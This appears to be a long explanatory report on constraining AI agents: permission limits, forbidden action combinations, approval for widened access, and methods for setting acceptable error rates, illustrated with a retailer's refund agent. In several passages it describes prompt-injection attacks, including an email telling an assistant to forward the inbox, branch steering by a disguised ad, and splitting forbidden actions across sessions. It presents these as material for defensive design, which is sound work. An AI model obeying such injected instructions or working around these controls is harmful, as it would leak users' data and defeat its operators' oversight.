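Permissions that seem modest individually can be dangerous in combination. In an example from Microsoft, an agent has access to email, files, support tickets and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent combine data and take actions, even though nobody authorized the combined access. The drug company MSD, the subject of another IMDA case study, limits this risk by confining agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's platform by default.

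Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

Meta reasons that the most serious attacks need all three. In its example, a spam message tells an email assistant to collect the contents of the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack requires the assistant to read an untrusted message (A), access private data (B) and send email to an outsider (C). Removing any one of these stops it. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without real private data, or send email only to trusted recipients or after a person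 has checked the draft. An agent can also change which of the three it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. If a task needs all three at once, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

The refund agent has all three properties because it reads messages from customers, can access orders and the payment system, and can pay refunds and send emails. Tighter limits are cheaper than having employees approve every refund. If the agent can read only the current customer's orders and email only that customer, an injection in the customer's message can extract only information the customer is already entitled to see. An injection could still cause a fraudulent payment, but the cap limits the loss.

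Whether these limits count as "another reliable check" is debatable. The rule treats each property as present or absent, so the ability to issue a $100 refund counts the same as open access to a bank account. The rule is therefore better for identifying dangerous designs than for approving safe ones. Meta warns that it does not address ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges, and that an agent that follows it can still fail, for instance because a user confirms a warning without reading it.

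**Removing the data.** Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, removed much of property B from the agent that runs its monthly payroll. According to IMDA's case study, salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay in a trusted execution environment, which uses hardware to isolate data and computation from the rest of the system, and all calculations on sensitive data happen there. The agent receives only the categories of any problems and reference codes that are meaningless by themselves. For example, it could learn that an expense claim is over the limit, but not who made it or what that person earns.

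Before each payroll run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies the records the agent can access, the contribution rates, the expense limits and the maximum bank transfer. The trusted environment checks every action against this credential and blocks any that exceed it.

If the agent's context contains no salaries, an injected instruction cannot extract one from it. A filter on outgoing messages gives weaker protection, because it has to recognize a salary to stop it. Terminal 3's approach still depends on the environment being secure and on the codes and categories revealing nothing sensitive. Some wrong payments could also still go through, because the maximum transfer is total base pay plus a margin. The case study gives no test results. The retailer can apply the same principle more simply with email templates that ordinary code fills in.

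Most access control checks each request separately. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send external email, and so can leak the documents without violating any single permission. Muruaga's system records the session's actions outside the model and checks each new request against a list of forbidden combinations. If "read confidential data" and "send externally" are a forbidden combination, the agent can do either in a session, but not both.

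An attacker can try to get around a forbidden pair by adding a step, such as copying the confidential data into a new file and sending that file through an internal channel. The system can also forbid ordered sequences of three or more actions. It blocks the action that would complete the sequence, even if harmless actions came in between.

Muruaga proves that, under certain assumptions, no series of permitted actions can produce a prohibited result. Suppose a result requires two actions and the list forbids that pair. Whichever action comes second, the first is already on record when the agent requests it, so the system refuses. The proof needs three assumptions:

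- Every prohibited result requires at least one pair of actions that is on the list.
- The system processes requests one at a time. Otherwise two agents working in parallel could each pass the check before the system had recorded either action.
- The list stays the same throughout the session.

The first is the hardest to satisfy, because people can only list results they have thought of. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list in one test, 39.9% of data-stealing attacks succeeded, compared with none under the complete list. Writing the list is manageable, though. Whoever writes it starts from the results to prevent and works back to the shortest series of actions that would produce each. In Muruaga's test settings, the list needed between three and nine pairs and at most eight longer sequences.

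The system also covers agents that pass work to other agents. The second agent gets only the permissions that the first agent has and its own role allows, and it is bound by every prohibition on either. Delegation therefore never gives an agent permissions that the delegating agent lacks.

Forbidding the refund agent from combining "read order" and "send email" would prevent its normal work, so the retailer would need narrower categories, such as "send email to anyone other than this customer". Repeated payments are the more relevant combination. Suppose a customer returns a $240 coat. If the payment system checks only that each refund is at most $100, the agent can pay $80 three times without an employee reviewing the case. To prevent this, the system has to count earlier refunds on the same order toward the limit.

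The payment system also has to store the refund totals permanently, so that they carry over between sessions. Muruaga's record covers only one session, so an attacker can get around it by splitting a forbidden combination across two. A customer could do this by closing the chat and opening another.

### The refund agent's policy

The retailer can now write the complete policy. The time limits and the limit per customer are illustrative.

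| Subject | Rule | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has its own account, owned by the head of customer service. Credentials last 15 minutes and cover one customer's case. | Login system |
| Reading orders | Only the logged-in customer's orders. The tool returns the item, price, delivery status and earlier refunds, but no name, address or card number. | Order system |
| Issuing refunds | Only on those orders, and only to the original payment method. The total for an order cannot exceed $100 or the price paid. | Payment system |
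| Overall refund limits | $200 per customer in any 90 days, and $15,000 a day across all customers. | Payment system |
| Writing emails | One per decision, to the address on file. The agent chooses a template and code fills in the details. | Email system |
| Deleting accounts | No tool. | Harness |
| Network | Connections only to the model and to the four systems above. | Sandbox |
| Length of a run | At most 10 passes through the loop. | Harness |
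| Requests over a refund limit | An employee decides. | Payment system |
| Everything else, including new functions of existing tools | Blocked until the owner approves it. | Harness |
| A check that fails to run | The request fails too. | All systems |
| Changes to this policy | Only the owner can make them. The agent has no access to the policy. | All systems |

Even if a fraudster gains complete control of the model through the comment box, the agent cannot open another customer's orders or send money to a new card. The fraudster can get refunds on their own real orders, but only up to $200 per account in 90 days, so they would need at least 75 accounts to reach the daily limit of $15,000. Breaking into other people's accounts would not bring in money directly, because refunds go back to the original payment method. This assumes that the login, order, payment and email systems apply their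 rules correctly.

The limit on refunds per customer also reduces the damage from poisoned memory, since a false note about a customer could cause a few wrong refunds but not one every week for a year.

The policy's drawbacks are that templates can't answer unusual questions and that a customer with several genuine returns may have to wait for an employee. If 3% of cases hit a limit, employees would review 300 a month at a cost of $600. The agent can still make wrong decisions within the limits, and the retailer has to control those with an acceptable error rate.

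### When nobody knows what the task will need

Unlike the refund agent, a general-purpose assistant may get a different task every few minutes. Christodorescu and colleagues extend their example of the agent that comments on an issue in a software project by having the user also ask for a summary of the issue, which requires different permissions. Clearing the agent's context would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Keeping the context means choosing new permissions when that context may contain an attacker's text. The researchers suggest writing policies in a language precise enough for software to work out how a new rule changes the agent's overall privileges.

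In Progent, a language model can propose wider permissions for an agent during a task. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a coworker's email. At first the policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the language model proposes a wider policy.

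A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. The system applies the new policy automatically only if it allows no such calls. Otherwise, the change requires approval.

One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if this instruction causes the model to propose a rule that allows the forwarding, the solver detects that the rule would expand the permissions, so the change needs approval.

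Progent guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, but its solver cannot determine whether they should grow. In this example, the legitimate and malicious requests for more access both come from text in an email, and whoever approves them has to tell them apart. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with injected attacks, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. A careful person could review that many, but the check gives little protection if the reviewer approves everything. A company can also set Progent to refuse every expansion, but some legitimate tasks will then fail.

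Microsoft recommends a similar approach with ordinary access controls. The agent has few permissions by default, receives extra ones for a particular job and loses them when the job ends. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. OpenAI advises pausing a task that goes beyond its original scope until someone approves the wider access. Pausing works poorly for an agent that runs overnight with nobody available, and Meta acknowledges that such background work is hard to fit into its rule.

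The objection is therefore a good argument against writing one fixed policy for an open-ended agent, but it doesn't justify giving the agent broad access from the start.

### When the agent operates a screen

Some agents operate a computer as an employee would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, so they have no separate refund tool to restrict. IMDA notes that such an agent can do anything a person could do with a computer and a browser. A rule about clicks is of little use, because you cannot tell from a click's position whether it will pay $35 or delete an account.

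Christodorescu and colleagues agree that it makes no sense to write policies for clicks and keystrokes. They point to ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the requests a browser sends to a website. If the refund agent clicked a refund button, the request would contain details such as the order number and the amount, and a rule could check these much as it would check a tool call. But ceLLMate needs the website's developers to explain what the requests mean. The retailer can do this for its own order system, but not for every site on the web.

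*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL's design to these agents. The planning model writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for what the screen might show. This prevents a malicious web page from adding new actions. But another model still has to look at the screen to choose a branch, and an attacker can manipulate what it sees. The paper calls this branch steering. In one example, the agent tries to close a cookie notice but clicks a malicious advertisement disguised as one. The guarantee about branches protects less here than it does for an agent with well-defined tools, because an attacker can change what a planned click does.

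Tests by Google and Singapore government agencies, described by IMDA, also show the need for simpler limits. In some cases, a screen-operating agent went to arbitrary web addresses when a malicious chatbot instructed it to. A list of permitted sites would prevent this. Meta suggests running a browsing agent in a sandbox without saved logins, so that a hijacked agent has no accounts to misuse. For an agent that must be logged in to do its work, the best protection is a limit in the system behind the screen. For example, the payment system can block automatic refunds above $100, whichever button the agent clicks.

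## How to work out an acceptable error rate for a given task

The $100 cap limits the cost of one wrong refund, but not the number of wrong refunds the agent pays. To limit that number, the retailer needs an acceptable error rate, the highest frequency of a defined kind of error it will accept for a defined task. To work one out, the retailer has to define an error and the unit for counting it, sort errors into severity classes, then estimate the loss and set a rate for each class.

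### What counts as an error, and per what

Two reviewers should agree on whether the same decision was wrong. The retailer could call a decision wrong if it departs from the refund procedure, given what the agent could have known at the time. Under this definition, paying a customer who lies convincingly about a cracked kettle is not an error, because a careful employee would have paid too. The retailer would count that loss as fraud.

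In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) similarly have the experts who currently do the work judge the AI's answers by the standards they apply to their own. But experts do not always agree, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the correct label for an action as a spread of reviewers' opinions. If two employees disagree about 3% of refund cases, the retailer needs to clarify its procedure before it can meaningfully hold the agent to a 0.5% error rate.

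A 1% error rate also needs a unit. At 1% per decision, the agent makes 100 wrong decisions a month, and a customer who files five claims a year has about a 5% chance of at least one wrong decision (1 − 0.99⁵). At 1% per step, with five steps to a case, nearly 500 cases a month would go wrong.

The retailer must also choose which total to divide the errors by. Suppose the agent pays 9,000 claims and refuses 1,000, and 90 of the refusals are wrong. Those 90 errors are 0.9% of all decisions but 9% of refusals.

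### Severity classes and losses

A severity class is a group of errors with similar consequences. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* sorts agents' actions by how serious a failure would be and how easily someone could reverse it. It lists financial transactions as irreversible, so a $5 refund is in the same category as a $5 million transfer. These categories are enough to decide which actions to monitor closely, but setting an acceptable error rate requires an estimate of the loss from an error.

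| Severity class | Example | Estimated loss per error |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The agent picks the wrong email template | $5 |
| Moderate | It pays a refund it should have refused | $40 |
| Serious | It refuses a valid claim | $80 |
| Severe | It deletes an account by mistake | $2,000 |
| Unpriced | It reveals a customer's address to someone dangerous | No meaningful figure |

The $80 is based on the assumption that one in five wrongly refused customers leaves and that each was worth $400 in future business. Wrongly deleting an account also loses the retailer that $400, but the retailer may then have to restore records, sort out open orders and compensate the customer, which could bring the total to $2,000. The refund agent no longer has a tool for deleting accounts, but the $2,000 figure is still useful because it shows how rarely an agent with that tool could be allowed to be wrong.

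### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose the agent had kept the tool and deleted 100 accounts a month alongside its 10,000 refund decisions. An overall accuracy of 99% would allow 101 errors. If all were wrong refunds, they would cost about $4,000. If 100 were wrong deletions, every deletion would be a mistake, and together they would cost about $200,000.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*. If the overall limit is α and a class makes up a share s of the total, the error rate within that class can be as high as α/s. They studied the separate fields of a tool call, such as the recipient and the text of an email. Fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of the total, so an overall limit of 1% could allow errors in about 8% of them. In one test with prompt injections, a system with an overall limit of 10% kept violations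 to 2.9% but let through every attacked field that determined where an action goes.

An average can also hide rare disasters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time could still cause a catastrophe in the other 1%. It measures harm separately, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. These weights suit comparisons between models, but they treat a severe violation as only four times as bad as a minor one. For the retailer, a deleted account costs 50 times as much as a wrong refund. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so a few hundred trouble-free trials are weak evidence about the catastrophic ones.

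### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that a decision is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of a review. Acting without review costs pL on average. If reviewers catch every error, review costs c. Acting without review is therefore cheaper when

p < c/L.

The highest acceptable error rate is 5% ($2/$40) for wrong refunds, 2.5% for wrong refusals and 0.1%, or one in 1,000, for wrongly deleted accounts.

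Real reviewers miss some errors. If they catch only a share d, review costs c plus the loss from the errors they miss, which is (1 − d)pL. Acting without review is then cheaper when pL < c + (1 − d)pL, which simplifies to

p < c/(dL).

If employees catch 80% of wrong refunds, the bound rises from 5% to 6.25% because the retailer gets less for its $2, not because the agent is any safer.

Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) accounts for this by assuming that the reviewer is right with a fixed probability q. If we ignore the cost of running the agent, the bound becomes c/L + (1 − q). If employees decide 98% of escalated refund cases correctly, the bound is 7%.

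These figures all change with the workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models reviewers as becoming less reliable as escalations accumulate. If the retailer's employees caught only 50% of errors on a busy day, the bound for refunds would be 10%. Because escalating more cases can make each review less useful, the retailer has to choose its threshold and staffing together.

**The break-even error rate is an upper bound, not a target.** At a 5% error rate, the agent would pay 500 wrong refunds a month. These would cost $20,000, the same as reviewing every decision. The retailer's budget of $2,000 a month allows an error rate of only 0.5%, so that should be its acceptable rate. For wrong email templates, the break-even rate is 40%. No retailer would want that many wrong emails, even if reviewing them cost more than it saved.

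The rule also shows why severity classes matter. In the earlier example, 9% of the agent's refusals were wrong, above the bound of 2.5%, even though these 90 errors made up 0.9% of all its decisions, well under 5%. The wrong refusals cost the retailer $7,200 a month. Reviewing all 1,000 refusals would cost $2,000 and, if employees caught 80% of the errors, save $5,760.

When an action can go wrong in several ways, its expected loss is the sum of the expected losses from each. For example, a payment might have a 4% chance of being wrong, for an expected loss of $1.60, and a 10% chance of going out with the wrong email, for an expected loss of $0.50. The total is $2.10, so a $2 review is worth paying for even though neither error rate exceeds its own bound.

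### Which cases to escalate

If every decision were equally likely to be wrong, the cheapest policy would be to review all of them or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an exception for errors that spread through later unreviewed actions. In its example, an agent's expected harm per action is a third of the review cost, and the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The case for partial review is weaker for the refund agent, whose expected loss at a 1% error rate is $0.40 per decision. By the same formula, reviewing some of its decisions would save money only if leaving them all unreviewed more than tripled the harm per decision.

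Some cases are riskier than others. Suppose that 1,000 of the month's claims come without a photo and the agent gets 8% of them wrong, compared with only 0.5% of the other 9,000. Reviewing the claims without photos costs $2,000 and catches 64 of the 80 errors, which saves $2,560. Reviewing the rest would cost $18,000 and save $1,440. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that a limited review budget saves the most when reviewers start with the cases that have the largest expected saving. Each additional review then saves less than the one before it.

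**Chow's rule.** This way of deciding is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives a rule for when a machine that recognizes patterns, such as printed characters, should reject an uncertain input and leave it for someone else to identify. It also describes how the error rate changes with the rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the version based on costs. In that version, if a correct answer costs nothing, the machine should reject an input when its probability of being right is below 1 − c/L, which is 95% for a refund.

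*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class can do better.

Language models often estimate their own accuracy badly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a threshold of 1 − c/L minimizes expected loss for an agent with accurate probabilities, then test whether models follow it. They gave eight models, all weaker than today's best, decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and test condition. They also differed in how sure they had to be before acting. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at an accuracy of about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at about 91%.

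Telling a model the costs helped in some cases. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, the model should have acted without escalating only if its chance of being correct was above 75%. GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice 65% of the time by default and 87% of the time when the researchers stated the costs and had it reason for longer. The researchers supplied an accuracy figure for each case, which a deployed agent may not have. The retailer would do better to set the threshold from reviewed cases and enforce it in ordinary code.

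### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, provide a way to set a threshold without treating the model's score as a probability. To keep unreviewed errors to 0.5% of decisions, the retailer could use their method as follows:

1. Take 999 past cases and have employees mark whether the agent's proposed decision on each was wrong.
2. Give each case a risk score. The score can come from any model, as long as the same model scores later cases.
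3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong decisions that score at or below it. These are the errors that would have gone through without review.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which (errors + 1)/(999 + 1) is at most 0.5%.

The threshold can therefore let through at most four errors in the 999 cases. The added 1 allows for the next case being wrong. The agent then acts on new cases that score at or below the threshold and escalates the rest. On average, the probability that a new case is both wrong and unreviewed is at most 0.5%. This guarantee holds even if the risk score is poor, but the agent then has to escalate more cases.

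The method can also limit the loss in dollars if the loss has a known maximum, which here is the $100 cap. A budget of $2,000 for 10,000 decisions is $0.20 per decision, so the condition becomes (total loss + $100)/1,000 ≤ $0.20. The unreviewed errors among the 999 cases may then cost at most $100 in total. Without a cap, a single error could cost any amount, so the retailer could not use the formula.

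The guarantee requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, in effect drawn from the same pool. A new product range, a new model or fraudsters who learn what scores well can break this assumption. The guarantee is also an average, so some months will exceed the limit. The method also requires that raising the threshold never reduces the loss. This is true of a count of unreviewed errors, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to some losses that don't meet this requirement.

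*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that operate a phone. It describes a 1% setting as ensuring that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but its formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the agent hands over. If the agent carries out only half of its proposals, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

Cho and Sun instead limit the error rate among the answers that go out without review. They tested their method on questions about financial reports, allowing up to 5% of the released answers to be wrong. As experts evaluated more answers, the share that the system could release rose from 2.5% to 24%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules released an answer after an automatic checker had repeatedly scored it highly. These rules either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most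 1.3% of answers. Even with Cho and Sun's method, experts still had to review about three-quarters of the answers.

A threshold that escalates everything would meet any limit. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which applies the method to whole agent runs, therefore finds the thresholds that meet the limit and then picks the most useful one.

Limits are hardest to guarantee for rare actions because there are few cases to review. With n reviewed cases, the lowest limit the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 0.1% on wrong deletions would take at least 999 reviewed deletions. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 examples of fields containing login credentials, so the lowest limit they could guarantee for those fields averaged between 6.7% and 64%, depending on the model. They pool these fields with other high-risk ones. The retailer doesn't need a limit on wrong deletions because its agent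 has no delete tool.

### From steps to whole tasks

Losses usually depend on whether the whole task succeeds, but engineers often measure single steps. If a task has n steps, each correct with probability s, and errors are independent and never corrected, the task succeeds with probability sⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 60% of the time, and a 69-step task just under half the time.

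For a task with n steps to succeed at a target rate of S, each step has to succeed at a rate of S^(1/n). For a 50-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to be right about 99.98% of the time. The refund agent, with five steps per case and a target of 99.5%, needs only about 99.9% per step. When the acceptable error rate for the task is small, dividing it by the number of steps gives approximately the acceptable error rate for each step.

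In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same reasoning to the time a task would take a person. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, requiring another "nine" of reliability, such as 99.9% instead of 99%, makes the tasks it can handle about ten times shorter. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% only on tasks of less than a minute.

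Ord changed his mind in a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggesting that agents become less likely to fail as a task continues. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for how long a task can be at 99% reliability. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data cannot establish a decline either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. A deployer who needs 99% reliability therefore cannot extrapolate well from success rates around 50%.

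**Correlated errors** can leave more cases entirely right than independent errors would at the same error rate per step. Suppose the agent misunderstands 1% of claims at the start and gets all five steps wrong on those, but makes no errors on other claims. Each step is right 99% of the time, and so is the whole case. If the errors were independent, the whole case would be right 95% of the time.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found a large effect of this kind in tests of 19 models on chains of up to 20 connected software tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single tasks, which would predict a success rate of about 35% on chains of 20 if failures were independent. It completed 72.7%. Part of the gap arose because the graders did not recheck every intermediate result in a chain. The rest is probably because a model that coped with the early parts of a chain tended to cope with the later ones.

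Correlated errors would make a bad month much worse, even if the average monthly loss were the same as with scattered errors. For example, if the agent misreads a new returns policy, it may get every claim under that policy wrong on the same day.

If a check catches and repairs 80% of errors at each step, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.2%, and the chance of completing 50 steps without an uncorrected error rises from about 60% to about 90%. The retailer can build such checks in code, for example by comparing the order number in a refund request with the one in the customer's claim.

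Relying on the agent to notice its own mistakes is riskier. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to analyze 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out runs in which agents recovered, so these figures don't measure how often agents correct themselves.

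Measuring steps in isolation may also overstate their reliability. In four experiments with two models, Zhao doubled the number of steps and found that accuracy fell even on the steps that the shorter and longer tasks shared. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Arithmetic that assumes independent errors can still rule out a hopeless design, such as a 50-step task with 99% reliable steps and no checks, but the retailer should measure the error rate on whole cases before deployment.

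### What expected loss leaves out

The break-even rule minimizes the cost to whoever does the calculation. When the agent refuses a valid $40 claim, the customer loses $40 that the retailer's $80 estimate doesn't include. Adding it raises the total to $120 and lowers the bound from 2.5% to 1.7%. If customers had nowhere else to shop, a wrong refusal would cost the retailer almost nothing, and the rule would permit any number of them. A deployer should therefore include losses to other people, especially those who can't take their business elsewhere.

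Even then, the total doesn't show how the harm is distributed. If 5% of customers write in a second language, their error rate could be as high as 20% when the overall rate is 1%, by the formula Rahman and colleagues use for rare fields. The retailer can set a separate acceptable rate for such a group, as it does for a severity class.

The break-even rule shouldn't be applied to some harms. It treats a 5% chance of losing $40 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2 million as equally bad, since both have an expected loss of $2. A small retailer could absorb a $40 loss every day but might not survive a $2 million one. Savings on review also can't offset disclosing someone's address to a violent former partner, or unlawfully refusing a customer because of their ethnicity. Rabanser and colleagues treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint for a related reason.

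For errors of this kind, the retailer should rely on permission limits and human approval instead. Someone still has to accept the residual risk, but expected loss isn't a good way to decide how much to accept.

The losses used to calculate the bound are still guesses. If the estimated loss from a deleted account is $400, the bound is 0.5%, but if the true loss is $2,000, the bound should be a fifth of that, 0.1%. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a similar threshold for when an agent is worth using and gives it a confidence interval, which widens as the average cost of failure becomes less certain. The interval helps only if the deployer has records of past failures from which to estimate that uncertainty.

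A simpler test is to ask how wrong the guess would have to be to change the decision. If the agent pays 1% of refunds wrongly, a $2 review is worthwhile only when a wrong refund costs more than $200. The cap limits the direct loss to $100, so the retailer can skip routine review of payments without knowing the average loss precisely. The retailer can't be as confident about refusals, because a lost customer might be worth $400 or $4,000. The calculation also treats errors one at a time, so it leaves out losses that build up when a fault repeats before anyone halts the agent.

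### Fixed ceilings, ALARP and the human baseline

The simplest alternative is a fixed ceiling on the error rate. In a 2024 article about a travel company's chatbot, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, gives an example tolerance statement that allows an error rate below 1% for bookings and inquiries. The article also sets a target of incorrect responses in less than 0.5% of interactions. It doesn't derive either figure, and it applies the same 1% to a wrong booking and to a wrong answer about opening hours. A ceiling is still easy to state and audit. In some regulated fields an authority sets one for everybody, but a company choosing its own needs a reason for the number.

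British safety law often requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. If an extra check would cut the refund agent's error rate from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent 50 errors a month, worth $2,000. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to $2,000 a month on the check. ALARP would probably require it even at $3,000 a month, because that isn't grossly more than $2,000.

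ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") deliberately favors safety and stops deployers from settling for an error rate they could easily improve. But it gives no number in advance, it relies on the same guesses about loss, and people can disagree about what is reasonable. A very poor agent could also pass if no affordable improvement exists, so ALARP also needs a maximum error rate.

**Matching the human.** A third approach is to require the agent to do at least as well as the people who do the job now. If employees get 2% of refund decisions wrong, it seems unreasonable to reject an agent that gets 1% wrong. This approach takes into account the downsides of not deploying an agent, and it avoids holding software to a standard that nobody meets.

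Comparing an agent's error rate with that of people requires a measured human error rate, which many companies lack, and the existing rate may itself be too high. An agent and a group of employees with the same average error rate can also fail in different ways. Twenty employees rarely make the same mistake on the same day, but one agent can repeat a mistake in every similar case, and a fraudster who finds wording that works can use it again. In the analysis that Ord discusses, an agent that matched people on medium-length tasks would tend to do better than them on very short tasks and worse on very long ones. The comparison should therefore cover each severity class and use tasks of the same length.

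The same applies to escalated cases, which are often the hard ones. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* shows that handing cases to a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. An employee who is right 98% of the time overall may do no better than the agent on a claim with contradictory evidence.

The retailer can combine these approaches by taking the lowest figure. For wrong refunds, the break-even rate is 5%, the employees' rate is 2% and the $2,000 budget allows 0.5%. The retailer would set the limit at 0.5%, then lower it further if an improvement were cheap.

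### Dayos: tiers without rates

Dayos, the automation company from IMDA's case study, sorted its IT tickets into three tiers by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review, without calculating any rates. These criteria roughly correspond to the terms of the break-even rule. Severity and reversibility determine the loss L, while the feasibility of review depends on its cost c and the share d of errors that reviewers would catch.

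| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user confirms |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
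| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases of new software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Sorting tickets by tier takes little data and avoids false precision about losses that nobody has measured. It also puts the strictest limits where a numerical method would. But tickets in the same tier can have very different losses. If an engineer's review cost $5 and a wrong answer to a status inquiry cost $10 to put right, the break-even error rate would be 50%. If mistakenly granting someone access to the payroll files cost $5,000, the rate would be 0.1%. The agent would handle both tickets the same way if they were both Tier 1.

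The check in Tier 1 also works less well for access requests, because a user who receives too much access has little reason to object, whereas one whose password reset fails will notice. Audits happen only every two weeks, so a mistaken grant could stay in place for two weeks or longer. Dayos could revoke the access, but could not undo what the person had already read.

Dayos plans to reconsider some Tier 3 actions as safeguards improve, but the case study doesn't specify what result would move a type of ticket up or down a tier. An acceptable error rate would set that threshold. For example, Dayos could let the agent apply a Tier 2 fix without approval once engineers were rejecting fewer than 1% of its proposals for that type of ticket, and require approval again if audits later found an error rate of more than 1%.

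## Error rates that regulated fields already accept

Several fields had explicit limits on failure long before AI agents existed. Aircraft makers work to a limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The US government will soon charge states that get 6% or more of their food-assistance payments wrong. The figures differ so much partly because a crash is much worse than a wrong payment, and partly because one measures failures per flight hour and the other measures the share of payments that are wrong.

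### Aircraft systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts aircraft system failures into classes by severity and limits how often each class may occur, with stricter limits for more serious classes. Its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives these limits as orders of magnitude.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
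| Major | Distress or possible injuries among passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Each limit applies to one failure condition, such as the loss of all cockpit displays. The limits are not acceptable crash rates, because one aircraft can have many failure conditions and crashes also have other causes.

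The one-in-a-billion limit for each catastrophic failure condition originated with Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours. They estimated that 10% of these came from hazards in the aircraft's systems, which suggested a limit of one in 10 million for all such hazards together. Because adding up the probability of every hazard proved impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because the resulting safety in service has been acceptable.

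The retailer could divide its own limit in the same way. If it accepts 50 wrong refunds a month and can think of five causes, it could allow ten errors, or 0.1% of decisions, for each. Meeting these five limits keeps the total within 50 only if the list of causes is complete.

Engineers can't directly test for a failure rate of one in a billion hours, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The FAA expects manufacturers to check that such failures are independent, and it generally doesn't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A refund agent checked by a second copy of the same model would do badly by this standard, because one misleading comment could cause both to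 make the same mistake.

If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen, the FAA will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as proof that it won't.

### Industrial safety functions

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems, such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown, that protect people from dangerous equipment. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The software company itemis lists a range for each level, and the upper ends are as follows.

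| Level | Function used rarely: dangerous failures per demand | Function used often or constantly: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Under 1 in 10 | Under 1 in 100,000 |
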